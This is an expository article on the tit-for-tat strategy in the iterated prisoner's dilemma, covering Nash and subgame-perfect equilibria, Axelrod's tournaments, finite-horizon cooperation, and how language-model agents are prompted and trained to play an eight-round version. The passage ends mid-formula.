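# Tit-for-tat and language-model agents in the eight-round prisoner's dilemma

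## The game, the strategy and how a language model plays

The iterated prisoner's dilemma is a game in which two players choose in each round whether to cooperate or defect, without knowing each other's choice. In any single round, a player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both players score higher if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the one-round game at the RAND Corporation in 1950. Economists, biologists and political scientists have since used the repeated version to study how cooperation can last among players who care only about their own score.

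Researchers now have language models, the systems behind chatbots, play the same game, and some train them on it. *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies* (Arumugam, Manku and Dhanda, 2026) describes training two small models on an eight-round version. A model trained this way might learn to reciprocate, cooperating with a player who cooperates and stopping when that player defects. It might instead learn to exploit, defecting against a player who will cooperate regardless, or to give in, cooperating with a player who never cooperates back. The usual test for telling these behaviors apart is tit-for-tat, a strategy that cooperates in the first round and then repeats the other player's previous move.

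### The stage game

A single round of the game is called the stage game. In the table below, the first number in each cell is the payoff to the player who chooses the row.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The four payoffs are T (temptation, 5) for defecting against a cooperator, R (reward, 3) for mutual cooperation, P (punishment, 1) for mutual defection and S (the sucker's payoff, 0) for cooperating with a defector.

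If the other player cooperates, a player earns 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If the other player defects, cooperating earns 0 and defecting earns 1. Defection is better in both cases, so a player doesn't need to guess what the other will do. Game theorists say that defection dominates cooperation.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player can gain by changing only their own. Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) point out in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models* that mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium in the stage game. If both are defecting, a player who switches alone to cooperation drops from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium because either player could go from 3 to 5 by switching to defection. Mutual defection is still worse for both players than mutual cooperation, since each gets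 1 instead of 3.

Other payoffs produce the same dilemma if T > R > P > S and 2R > T + S (Knight, Campbell and colleagues, 2025, *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*). Under the first condition, each player scores more by defecting whatever the other does, yet both score more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. The second condition matters only when the game is repeated, where it ensures that two players score more in total by always cooperating than by taking turns defecting on each other. With the usual payoffs, taking turns gives the pair a total of 5 points a round, while cooperating gives them 6. If T were 7 instead of 5, taking turns would give them 7.

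### Tit-for-tat and the strategies around it

In the repeated game, a strategy is a complete plan that specifies a first move and a response to everything that might happen afterwards. The equilibrium test applies to these plans. Tit-for-tat can pass it when the game has no known end, but fails it when both players know which round is last.

Many of the standard strategies depend only on the previous round, so Pal and colleagues can write each of them as five entries. C stands for cooperate and D for defect, and in each pair of letters the strategy's own last move comes first.

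| Strategy | Round 1 | After C, C | After C, D | After D, C | After D, D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tit-for-tat | C | C | D | C | D |
| AlwaysDefect | D | D | D | D | D |
| AlwaysCooperate | C | C | C | C | C |
| Grim trigger | C | C | D | D | D |
| Generous tit-for-tat | C | C | mostly D | C | mostly D |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | C | C | D | D | C |
| Forgiver | C | C | D | C | C |

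Grim trigger cooperates until the other player first defects and then defects for the rest of the game. Generous tit-for-tat sometimes cooperates after the other player defects. Win-stay, lose-shift repeats its move after a payoff of 5 or 3 and changes it after a payoff of 1 or 0. Forgiver differs from tit-for-tat only after both players defect, when it cooperates.

Against AlwaysDefect, tit-for-tat pays for one cooperative move and no more (points in brackets):

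| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tit-for-tat | C (0) | D (1) | D (1) | D (1) |
| AlwaysDefect | D (5) | D (1) | D (1) | D (1) |

After eight rounds, tit-for-tat has 7 points and AlwaysDefect has 12. AlwaysCooperate would lose to AlwaysDefect 0 to 40. Two tit-for-tat players would score 24 points each, so AlwaysDefect beats tit-for-tat but scores half of what it could have by cooperating.

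Tit-for-tat and grim trigger behave differently against a player who defects once, in round three, and otherwise always cooperates. Tit-for-tat defects once in reply and then returns to cooperation, and both players finish with 23 points. Grim trigger defects from round four to the end and wins 31 to 11. A trained model's high score against a partner who has gone back to cooperating can therefore come simply from never forgiving a defection.

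Tit-for-tat can never finish ahead of its opponent. With these payoffs, it falls 5 points behind when the opponent switches from cooperation to defection, or defects in the first round, and it catches up when the opponent returns to cooperation. These changes alternate, starting with a defection, so tit-for-tat finishes either level or 5 points behind, however long the game.

### Axelrod's tournaments

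Tit-for-tat became famous for winning a tournament, although it can never outscore its opponent in a single match. In 1979 Robert Axelrod, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, invited researchers to submit computer programs for a round-robin tournament. He published the results in *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980). Each of the fourteen programs played all the others, a copy of itself and a program that moved at random, and total points decided the ranking. Anatol Rapoport's entry, tit-for-tat, was the simplest of the fourteen and came first. It averaged 504 points a match, compared with the 600 that uninterrupted mutual cooperation would have earned.

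*More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980) describes the second tournament, whose 62 entrants could study the results of the first. Tit-for-tat won again. In his 1984 book, Axelrod attributed its success to being "nice, retaliatory, forgiving, and clear", where nice means never defecting first. Elsewhere he added that it was not envious, meaning that a player using it does not try to outscore the other player.

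The two tournaments differed in whether players knew when a match would end, which matters for a game of eight rounds. Matches in the first lasted exactly 200 rounds, according to *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Amnon Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015), and the entrants knew this. In the second, Axelrod drew five match lengths in advance and kept them from the players, so nobody could plan for the last round.

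The known ending affected the first tournament's scores. Against the programs that finished second and sixth, tit-for-tat scored 595 points to their 600, which is exactly what 198 rounds of mutual cooperation followed by two rounds of defection by the other side would produce. Rapoport and colleagues then used the same score table to replay the tournament in a different format, with three groups of five whose winners meet in a final. Across all 756,756 ways of forming the groups, the second-placed program won 30.0% of the time, the sixth-placed 24.8% and tit-for-tat 11.0%. Judging by the table, this is probably because the finals consisted almost entirely of programs that cooperate with one another, and among those the only points left to gain are at the very end.

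Tit-for-tat's original first place owed much to its scores against two less cooperative programs further down the ranking. It earned 597 points from each, while most of the other nice entries fell into long stretches of mutual defection with them. Tit-for-tat won no matches, so it would have come last if the entries had been ranked by matches won instead of points.

Knight and colleagues recovered the original Fortran code of the entries in the second tournament and reran it 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won about 63% of the runs. Otto Borufsen's entry, which plays much like tit-for-tat but has ways to escape mutual retaliation, won 31%. Tit-for-tat's original victory was therefore the most likely result, but different random numbers could easily have produced another winner. The field also suited tit-for-tat. Many entrants had designed their programs with the first tournament in mind, and players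 cooperated in 75% of all moves.

Outside that field tit-for-tat does less well:

- When Knight and colleagues flipped 1% of moves at random, it fell behind Borufsen's program, which itself came only tenth. One accidental defection between two tit-for-tat players starts a cycle in which they defect on each other in turn, for an average of 2.5 points instead of 3.
- In their enlarged tournament of 272 strategies, no original entry finished higher than sixteenth. Most of the top places went to strategies that researchers had produced by automated training, and these appear to have gained part of their lead by exploiting weaker players.
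- In a 176-strategy tournament repeated 50,000 times, which *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017) reports, tit-for-tat never won once.
- Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, ran 195 strategies through thousands of tournaments and found none that performs well across diverse conditions.

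Winning a tournament therefore depends on the opponents, the scoring rule and the length of the matches, as well as the strategy itself. Tit-for-tat remains a good yardstick because its behaviour is easy to predict, opponents can exploit it for only one round at a time, and it does not take advantage of a steady cooperator. A model that plays like tit-for-tat is reciprocating, whether or not it would win a tournament.

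### Turning a language model into a player

A language model takes in text and produces more text. To make it a player, a researcher writes the rules and the history of the game into a prompt, and a small program extracts a move from the reply. The program calculates the points, adds the round to the history and sends the next prompt. The model keeps no memory between these calls, so the prompt has to include any information about earlier rounds that it is meant to use.

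Pal and colleagues publish their prompts in full. In each one, they tell the model that it is interacting with another agent over several rounds, list the points for all four outcomes and explain that the final reward is the total over all rounds. They call the two moves L and R, because words like "cooperate" might lead a model to draw on text about the prisoner's dilemma from its training data. At the end of the prompt, they ask for a single letter and no explanation.

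They use this set-up in two ways. In one, the prompt reports only the previous round, and the researchers ask for a move 50 times in each of five situations: the opening round and the four possible outcomes of the round before. This gives five frequencies of cooperation, one for each column of the strategy table above. In the other, two models play a match of ten rounds, and every prompt lists all earlier moves and points. The players are told either "The interaction lasts 10 rounds" or "The interaction lasts at least 10 rounds", which determines whether they know when the match will end.

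Arumugam and colleagues let the model reason in writing before it chooses COOPERATE or DEFECT. Generation stops once one of those words appears on the last line of the reply. Across the study's five games, between 3% and 9% of replies contain no readable move, depending on the game and the model. The program then adds a short request for a final action and, considering only the beginnings of legal moves, selects the one to which the model assigns the highest probability as the next piece of text. This always produces a move, but it may not be the one the written reasoning was leading to. Because tit-for-tat copes badly with accidental defections, such an error could affect the score in more than one round.

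### Imitation, reward and advantage

Training, unlike prompting, changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine which text it produces. Two kinds of training matter here.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate example answers by making such answers more probable. For the prisoner's dilemma, Arumugam and colleagues used simple programs that played known strategies, including tit-for-tat, to generate the examples. Each example pairs a game history with a line or so of reasoning from a template and the strategy's move. The model gets no information about how many points the example answers earn, so it will copy a poor strategy as readily as a good one.

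In reinforcement learning, the model plays the game and a program scores the result with a number called the reward. Training then makes the moves that led to high rewards more likely, without anyone telling the model which move was right. If the reward is the model's own points, what it learns will depend heavily on its opponents. Over eight rounds against AlwaysCooperate, for example, a model earns 40 points by always defecting and 24 by always cooperating.

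A raw reward is hard to interpret, since 3 points may be a triumph against one player and a missed chance against another. Training procedures therefore use the advantage, which measures how much better an action turned out than the average against which it is compared. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method that researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024, gets that average from a group of attempts at the same task:

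advantage = (reward of this attempt − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes attempts with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely. A limit on the size of each update and a penalty for moving away from the starting model keep the changes gradual. If every attempt in the group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the rewards. A bonus or penalty given equally to the whole group also cancels out, because it shifts the average by the same amount.

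The choice of which rewards to compare can reverse the advantages. Suppose one attempt against tit-for-tat cooperates in all eight rounds and another defects in all eight. Their totals are 24 and 12, the average is 18, and the advantages are +1 for cooperating and −1 for defecting. If only the first round's points are compared, cooperation earns 3 and defection 5, the average is 4, and the signs are reversed. This comparison leaves out the retaliation that makes defection a bad idea, because tit-for-tat doesn't retaliate until round two.

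## When tit-for-tat is an equilibrium and when it is not

Two tit-for-tat players cooperate in every round, regardless of the game's length or what they know about it. But whether their strategies form a Nash equilibrium depends on what they know about when the game ends. With an indefinite horizon, chance determines after each round whether there will be another. With a known horizon, the players learn at the start which round is the last. With a hidden horizon, the experimenter has fixed the last round but doesn't tell the players which it is.

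### The indefinite horizon

Suppose the game continues after each round with probability d. It then lasts 1/(1 − d) rounds on average, and a point in the next round is worth only d points now because that round may never happen. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry, it makes little mathematical difference whether d is the chance of continuing or a discount on later points. Many reinforcement learning methods use such a discount, so the same thresholds apply to agents that train with one on an endless game.

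Against tit-for-tat, a player who always cooperates expects 3 + 3d + 3d² + … = 3/(1 − d) points.

Defecting in every round earns 5 points in the first round and 1 point in each later round, for an expected total of 5 + d/(1 − d). Compared with cooperating, the player gains 2 points in the first round and loses 2 in each later round. The expected loss is at least as large as the gain if d ≥ 1/2.

A player can also alternate between defecting and cooperating. Because tit-for-tat copies each move one round late, the player's payoffs are 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, for a total of 5/(1 − d²). Compared with always cooperating, each defection gains 2 points, then loses 3 in the next round when tit-for-tat retaliates. The next round occurs with probability d, so alternating does no better than always cooperating if 3d ≥ 2, or d ≥ 2/3.

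The table gives the expected totals against tit-for-tat.

| d | Average length | Always cooperate | Always defect | Defect once, then cooperate | Alternate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | 1.7 rounds | 5.00 | 5.67 | 5.80 | 5.95 |
| 0.6 | 2.5 rounds | 7.50 | 6.50 | 7.70 | 7.81 |
| 2/3 | 3 rounds | 9.00 | 7.00 | 9.00 | 9.00 |
| 0.8 | 5 rounds | 15.00 | 9.00 | 14.60 | 13.89 |
| 7/8 | 8 rounds | 24.00 | 12.00 | 23.38 | 21.33 |

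Against tit-for-tat, no plan does better than the best of these three: cooperating throughout, defecting throughout or alternating. Garrido-Merchán (2026) explains in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that tit-for-tat's next move depends only on the player's last move. The player therefore faces only two situations: tit-for-tat is about to cooperate, or it is about to defect. The future looks the same each time a situation comes up, so at least one best plan always makes the same choice in that situation. Because tit-for-tat opens by cooperating, such a plan must be one of the three.

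A single defection followed by steady cooperation pays if d is below 2/3, as the row for d = 0.6 shows. Alternating pays under the same condition, but Garrido-Merchán treats it as the only deviation that takes a d as high as 2/3 to deter. Defecting twice before returning to cooperation pays only if d is below about 0.55.

For other payoffs, a pair of tit-for-tat players is in Nash equilibrium if

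d ≥ max[(T − R)/(T − P), (T − R)/(R − S)].

The first fraction comes from permanent defection and the second from alternating. The second is larger whenever T + S is greater than R + P, as here (5 against 4). It is below 1 only if 2R > T + S, as the repeated game requires. If that condition failed, tit-for-tat would not be an equilibrium however likely the game was to continue.

Grim trigger only has to meet the first threshold, 1/2, because a player who defects against it cannot restore cooperation. Tit-for-tat needs a longer game because its punishment is lighter.

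The threshold of d = 2/3 corresponds to an average game length of three rounds. A game that lasts eight rounds on average has d = 7/8, which is well above the threshold, but a single defection still lowers the player's average total by only about 0.6 of a point out of 24. Game lengths also vary a lot, with one game in eight ending after the first round and about a third going past the eighth. A learning algorithm might need many games to detect such a small difference in score.

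The choice of d can also determine an experiment's result. Garrido-Merchán describes an experimenter who observes defection at d = 0.4 and cooperation at d = 0.6. The threshold for grim trigger lies between these values, so the result may reflect the discount factor rather than the learning algorithm.

### Why tit-for-tat is not subgame-perfect

The Nash test compares total payoffs from the start of the game. Two tit-for-tat players never defect on each other, so the test doesn't check whether either would be wise to retaliate if the other defected. A subgame-perfect equilibrium has to pass the Nash test after every possible history of play, including those the two strategies would never produce.

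The Northwestern University handout *Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* tests for subgame perfection one move at a time. A pair of strategies is subgame-perfect if no player can ever gain by changing a single move and then going back to the strategy. Tit-for-tat has four situations to check, one for each outcome of the previous round. The table shows these checks for the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, with the player's own last move listed first.

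| Previous round | Tit-for-tat's move | Total if the player follows it | Total if the player changes this one move | Following it is best if |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C, C | Cooperate | 3/(1 − d) | 5/(1 − d²) | d ≥ 2/3 |
| C, D | Defect | 5/(1 − d²) | 3/(1 − d) | d ≤ 2/3 |
| D, C | Cooperate | 5d/(1 − d²) | 1/(1 − d) | d ≥ 1/4 |
| D, D | Defect | 1/(1 − d) | 5d/(1 − d²) | d ≤ 1/4 |

Suppose the other player has defected once and both then follow tit-for-tat. They take turns defecting from then on, and the player who retaliates first expects a total of 5/(1 − d²). If that player forgives instead, both return to cooperation and the expected total is 3/(1 − d). Forgiving is better when d is above 2/3. With d = 7/8, forgiving earns an expected 24 points and retaliating earns 21.3. So for any d above 2/3, tit-for-tat is an equilibrium only because of a threat to retaliate, even though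 carrying out that threat would earn a player less than forgiving.

After both players defect, tit-for-tat has them defect forever, which is worth 8 points to each when d = 7/8. A player who instead cooperates once and then returns to tit-for-tat expects 18.7 points, since the two will take turns defecting. Continuing to defect is best only when d ≤ 1/4, but tit-for-tat is not even a Nash equilibrium at values that low, so no value of d satisfies all four conditions.

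Kalai, Samet and Stanford (1988), in *A Note on Reactive Equilibria in the Discounted Prisoner's Dilemma*, found the exact requirements for any payoffs. Written with T, R, P and S, they are two equations that must hold together:

T + dS = (1 + d)R

S + dT = (1 + d)P

They explain why these are equations and not just inequalities. Suppose Ann and Bob both play tit-for-tat, and Ann cooperated in the last round. Bob will now cooperate and afterwards copy Ann, whether he cooperated or defected in that round. Each of Ann's possible moves therefore earns her the same in both cases, yet tit-for-tat has her cooperate if Bob cooperated and defect if he defected. Both moves can be best only if they earn the same amount. That gives the first equation, and the case where Ann defected gives the second.

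Adding the two equations gives T + S = R + P. The usual payoffs don't satisfy this, so with them tit-for-tat is not subgame-perfect at any d. The handout's payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 do satisfy it, and with them all four conditions hold only at d = 1/2. Kalai and colleagues call an equilibrium of this kind "accidental". They also prove a more general result about strategies that, like tit-for-tat, respond only to the other player's past moves. If at least one player uses such a strategy, and the pair of strategies remains subgame-perfect when that player's opponent becomes slightly more or less patient, then both players must defect in every round.

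Cooperation can be subgame-perfect, but each player's strategy must then respond to that player's own defections too. For example, if grim trigger responds only to the other player's defections, a player who has just defected alone is supposed to cooperate in the next round, even though the other player will defect from then on. In the version in the strategy table above, both players defect after either one does, and this version is subgame-perfect for d ≥ 1/2.

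A more forgiving alternative has both players defect for a fixed number of rounds after any defection and then return to cooperation. With two rounds of punishment, this is an equilibrium for d above about 0.618, and with three rounds, for d above about 0.544. The handout derives these figures for its own payoffs, but they also apply here because in both games the gain from defecting on a cooperator equals the loss from one round of mutual defection.

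If a model lets a single defection pass, that is weak evidence about whether it is giving in. Forgiving is the better reply to another tit-for-tat player in a long enough game, but against AlwaysDefect it only loses another point.

### Eight announced rounds

Suppose the game lasts exactly eight rounds and both players know it. A player can find the best reply to tit-for-tat by working backward from the last round. The best move in each round depends on whether tit-for-tat is about to cooperate or defect, and on how many points the player can still earn.

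The player defects in round eight because tit-for-tat has no later round in which to retaliate. Defecting scores 5 if tit-for-tat cooperates in that round and 1 if it defects.

If tit-for-tat is about to cooperate in round seven, a player who cooperates earns 3 and can then earn 5 by defecting in round eight, for a total of 8. A player who defects in round seven earns 5 but can earn only 1 in round eight, for a total of 6. If tit-for-tat is about to defect in round seven, the player should still cooperate, because that earns 0 and then 5 in the last round, while defecting twice earns 2. The same reasoning, applied backward to the earlier rounds, gives the rest of the table.

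| Round | Best move and points still to come if tit-for-tat is about to cooperate | The same if tit-for-tat is about to defect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | Defect, 5 | Defect, 1 |
| 7 | Cooperate, 8 | Cooperate, 5 |
| 6 | Cooperate, 11 | Cooperate, 8 |
| 5 | Cooperate, 14 | Cooperate, 11 |
| 4 | Cooperate, 17 | Cooperate, 14 |
| 3 | Cooperate, 20 | Cooperate, 17 |
| 2 | Cooperate, 23 | Cooperate, 20 |
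| 1 | Cooperate, 26 | (does not arise) |

The best reply to tit-for-tat is to cooperate for seven rounds and defect in the eighth. This earns 7 × 3 + 5 = 26 points, compared with 24 for playing tit-for-tat, and leaves the other player with 21. Since one player can gain 2 points by switching, two tit-for-tat players are not in Nash equilibrium.

This last-round defection requires the player to identify the eighth round. A program that sees only the previous round can't do this, but a language model can if its prompt includes the whole history and the total number of rounds.

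Last-round defection is not an equilibrium either. If both players plan it, each gets 22 points, but either could get 24 by defecting from round seven. If both defect from round seven, either could gain by defecting from round six. In the table below, both players cooperate until the round shown and defect from then on.

| Both defect from | Points each | Points for a player who starts one round earlier |
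| --- | --- | --- |
| Never | 24 | 26 |
| Round 8 | 22 | 24 |
| Round 7 | 20 | 22 |
| Round 6 | 18 | 20 |
| Round 5 | 16 | 18 |
| Round 4 | 14 | 16 |
| Round 3 | 12 | 14 |
| Round 2 | 10 | 12 |
| Round 1 | 8 | (not possible) |

At each step, the first player to defect one round earlier gains 2 points, but once the other does the same, both are 2 points worse off than before the step. The process stops only when both defect in every round and score 8 each, a third of what two tit-for-tat players would earn.

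Backward induction shows that the only subgame-perfect equilibrium is for both players to defect in every round after every history. In round eight, defection is best whatever has happened before. Moves in round seven therefore can't affect play in round eight, so defection is best in round seven too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The argument doesn't require the players to go through these steps themselves.

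Even without the stricter test, a pair of strategies is an equilibrium only if neither player ever cooperates. In any other pair, there is a last round in which either player might cooperate. Both defect in all later rounds and earn 1 point in each. A player who might cooperate in that round would gain at least a point immediately by defecting instead. The other player may react, but someone who keeps defecting never gets less than 1 point a round, so the player wouldn't lose the gain later.

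Every Nash equilibrium of the finite game leads to defection in every round, but the equilibrium strategies can differ. *Rational cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) is therefore not strictly correct in calling defection at each stage the only Nash equilibrium. For example, a player could plan to defect in every round, but to cooperate in round six if they had cooperated by mistake in round five. This plan and AlwaysDefect form a Nash equilibrium, because the mistake never happens when both players follow their strategies. The equilibrium isn't subgame-perfect, because after the mistake the player would do better by defecting in round six.

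The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives another example, a plan that defects unless the other player cooperated at a particular point. With the payoffs used here, that plan is not an equilibrium. If cooperating in round five gets the other player to cooperate in round six, a player loses 1 point in round five and gains 4 in round six.

Real players often cooperate despite a known end, and Kreps and colleagues attribute this to uncertainty about the other player's options, motives or behavior.

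### The hidden horizon

If the experimenter has fixed the game at eight rounds but the players don't know it, their best choices depend on how long they believe the game will last rather than on its true length. Against an opponent who is certain to play tit-for-tat, a player's best choice in each round depends on how likely they think another round is.

Defecting against tit-for-tat gains a player 2 points now. If there is another round, the player then faces defection instead of cooperation, which lowers their later score by 3 to 4 points. The reduction is 3 for a player who would then want to return to cooperation, and 4 if the next round turns out to be the last, because defecting there earns 1 instead of 5. Cooperation is therefore a best reply if the player puts the chance of another round at 2/3 or more, and defection is better if the chance is below 1/2. Between 1/2 and 2/3, the better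 choice depends on how many further rounds the player expects.

Suppose both players believe the game will last six to twelve rounds, with each length equally likely. In round eight, five lengths are still possible and four of them involve another round, so the chance of continuing is 4/5. Cooperating with a tit-for-tat player is then a best reply in all eight rounds of the actual game.

Even so, two tit-for-tat players are not in equilibrium under these beliefs, because their strategies also cover round twelve, where defecting would gain 2 points at no risk. If both players know that twelve is the maximum, and each knows that the other knows, backward induction leads to defection in every round from twelve back to one, even though the game will stop at round eight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this observation to Gregory Kavka in 1983. Its example is a shopkeeper and a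 customer who are sure they will never make more than a trillion transactions. In principle, that limit is enough to rule out cooperation from the first sale.

The induction doesn't require a maximum number of rounds, as the encyclopedia notes in discussing an argument by Becker and Cudd. If the players know that the chance of another round will eventually fall and stay low enough, they can calculate a round in which future punishment no longer outweighs the immediate gain from defecting, and the induction starts there. The encyclopedia objects that this demands a lot of the players, since each would have to identify the same distant round, expect the other to have done so, and expect the other to expect it. More complicated beliefs make the argument less convincing as a prediction of what anyone will do.

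If the players instead believe in every round that there is a 7/8 chance of another round, they reason as they would in a game with an indefinite horizon. Tit-for-tat is then a Nash equilibrium relative to those beliefs, even though the experimenter knows the game will end after round eight.

Axelrod (2000) writes that players have an incentive to develop reciprocal cooperation because they don't know when the game will end. This holds only if the players also think further rounds are sufficiently likely and have no shared maximum number of rounds from which to reason backwards.

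A language model's beliefs about whether another round will follow are hard to establish. When Pal and colleagues tell a model that the interaction lasts "at least 10 rounds", another round is certain up to round nine, so cooperation is a best reply to tit-for-tat until then. From round ten, the prompt gives no basis for estimating the probability of another round, so whether defection is a mistake depends on the model's own guess, which nobody has recorded.

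### What "tit-for-tat is the equilibrium" can mean

Even in a game with an indefinite horizon and a high enough d, tit-for-tat is only one of very many equilibria. According to the folk theorem, if some mixture of the four outcomes gives both players an average payoff above the 1 that each can secure by always defecting, then some subgame-perfect equilibrium gives them those same averages, provided d is close enough to 1.

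Two players can create such an equilibrium by following a sequence of moves with the right averages and both defecting forever if either departs from it. They could, for example, take turns defecting on each other. The player whose turn it is to cooperate gets 0 in that round but 5 in the next, which is worthwhile if d ≥ 1/4. Taking turns can therefore be an equilibrium in games too short on average to support steady cooperation.

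The results can also be very unequal. Garrido-Merchán calculates that one player can average as much as 4.327 points a round while the other gets 1.01. Two players who always defect are also in equilibrium at any value of d, and that equilibrium is subgame-perfect. Garrido-Merchán therefore argues that reporting that two agents reached an equilibrium of this game "conveys almost nothing". Such agents could have learned to reciprocate, to exploit or never to cooperate.

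The same difficulty arises outside two-player games. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a donation game for groups of language-model agents, in which one agent can pay a cost c to give another a benefit b. The same two agents never meet twice, so only others who know an agent's record can reward or punish it. With a known last round, the only subgame-perfect equilibrium is for nobody to donate. With an infinite horizon and public records, donating can be an equilibrium if d ≥ c/b, but universal refusal is still one too. Theory doesn't settle which equilibrium the agents will reach, so Zhu and colleagues test this with experiments.

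Calling tit-for-tat "the equilibrium" is therefore never quite right. With the usual payoffs and an indefinite horizon, two tit-for-tat players are in a Nash equilibrium, though not a subgame-perfect one, if the chance of another round is at least 2/3. If the horizon is hidden, whether they are in equilibrium also depends on their beliefs. If the players are told there will be eight rounds, tit-for-tat is not an equilibrium and can serve only as a standard of reciprocal behavior. Arumugam and colleagues seem to intend it as such a standard when they list it as the equilibrium of their eight-round game. For a model that knows the length, the best reply to tit-for-tat is to cooperate until the last round and then defect, which scores 26, 2 points more than cooperating throughout.

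## Why players cooperate although the last round is known

By backward induction, two players who know that their game lasts eight rounds should defect in every round. People seldom play that way. *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017) reports that Flood and Dresher tried the game on two economists in 1950 and observed some cooperation, as did later experimenters. Theorists have offered several explanations, and each gives a reason to compare play in a finite game with a cooperative standard, though that standard isn't always tit-for-tat.

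### Settling for nearly the best

Roy Radner suggested in 1986 that players may be content with a score close to the best they could get. In an approximate equilibrium, or epsilon-equilibrium, no player can gain more than a small amount ε by changing only their own strategy. If two players use tit-for-tat for eight rounds, either could gain 2 points by defecting in the last round, which averages 0.25 a round. They are in approximate equilibrium if neither cares about a gain that small. A longer game doesn't change the 2-point gain, so over 80 rounds it would average 0.025 a round.

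Many other strategies are approximate equilibria under the same tolerance as tit-for-tat. For example, if both players plan to defect from round eight, or from round five, either could gain exactly 2 points by starting one round earlier. AlwaysDefect is an exact equilibrium. Radner's idea can explain why players don't rush to defect first, but not in which round they will stop cooperating. Averaging over the whole game also understates the temptation at the end, since a player in round eight is choosing between 3 points and 5.

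### Doubt about the other player

Kreps and colleagues attribute cooperation to doubt about the opponent, and a simplified example shows that this doubt needn't be large. Suppose the opponent plays tit-for-tat with probability p and AlwaysDefect otherwise. The table gives a player's total over eight rounds.

| Player's plan | Against tit-for-tat | Against AlwaysDefect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tit-for-tat for seven rounds, then defect | 26 | 7 |
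| AlwaysDefect | 12 | 8 |

The first plan does at least as well on average if

26p + 7(1 − p) ≥ 12p + 8(1 − p).

This simplifies to 14p ≥ 1 − p, or p ≥ 1/15. Opening with cooperation risks 1 point to gain 14, so a one-in-fifteen chance of meeting a reciprocator is enough to justify it.

A player has a stronger alternative than AlwaysDefect, though, because in this example the opponent's first move reveals their strategy. The player can defect in round one, switch to cooperation in round two if the opponent cooperated, and defect again in round eight. This earns 25 points against tit-for-tat and 8 against AlwaysDefect, so cooperating from the start is better only if p is above 1/2. If the reciprocator plays grim trigger instead, the player can't restore cooperation after defecting, and a p above 1/15 is again enough to make cooperation the best opening. Because tit-for-tat forgives a defection,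 it gives players less reason than grim trigger does to cooperate in round one.

The model of Kreps and colleagues also relies on imitation by the opponents who aren't tit-for-tat players. These opponents are calculating players, not fixed defectors. A calculating player who defects in round one earns 5 points but reveals its type, because tit-for-tat never defects first. If only that player's type was in doubt, backward induction now applies and both defect to the end, which gives the first defector a total of 12. By copying tit-for-tat for six rounds and defecting in the seventh, the same player could earn 24, provided the other is still cooperating. Calculating players therefore make mostly the same moves as tit-for-tat without following that strategy, and cooperation breaks down only in the last few rounds.

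James Andreoni and John Miller tested this account in 1993 with ten-round games, which Embrey and colleagues re-analyzed. Players who had a 50% chance of facing a computer that played tit-for-tat cooperated most. Two other groups, whose chance was 0.1% or zero, cooperated less, at similar rates. So beliefs about the opponent matter. But cooperation rose when Cox and colleagues (2015) showed players how their opponents had behaved in earlier games, although removing doubt about opponents should have weakened the reason to build a reputation.

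Selten and Stoecker (1986) raise another objection in *End Behavior in Sequences of Finite Prisoner's Dilemma Supergames*. If the theory were right, even beginners would cooperate until near the end and then defect. In their experiment, people first had to learn to cooperate and only afterwards discovered the advantage of defecting late.

### Limited memory

Abraham Neyman proved in 1985 that players can cooperate even when they know which round is last, if they are limited to simple strategies. He modeled each player as an automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states. Each state specifies a move, and the other player's move determines the next state. Tit-for-tat and grim trigger each need two states.

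Cooperating for seven rounds and defecting in the eighth takes a machine with eight states, because it has to count the rounds. If a machine with seven or fewer states has cooperated for seven rounds with an opponent who also cooperates, it will be back in an earlier state by round eight and will cooperate again. Last-round defection is the only plan that scores more against grim trigger than the 24 points from cooperating throughout. Two grim-trigger players are therefore in equilibrium if neither can use more than seven states.

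With the usual payoffs, tit-for-tat isn't an equilibrium when the limit is anywhere from four to seven states, although grim trigger is. A machine with four states can repeat the cycle C, C, C, D, which earns 25 points against tit-for-tat over eight rounds. Compared with cooperating throughout, the defection in round four loses one point overall, but the one in round eight gains two.

Neyman also showed that near-complete cooperation is possible even with many more states than rounds, if the game is long enough. But a person can easily count eight rounds, and so can a language model whose prompt lists every earlier move. Limited memory is a more natural explanation for cooperation in games of hundreds of rounds.

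### One rule for every round

The more recent *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games* (Mehmet Mars Seven, 2026) restricts players differently. It defines a "simple Nash equilibrium", in which each player chooses a single lottery and uses it at every decision. In the prisoner's dilemma, the lottery is a probability of following grim trigger. The player draws again each round and either follows grim trigger or does the opposite of what it prescribes. The two players' probabilities are in equilibrium if neither player could score more on average by choosing a different one.

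Following grim trigger with certainty is an equilibrium for both players if and only if

(H − 1)(R − P) ≥ 2(T − R),

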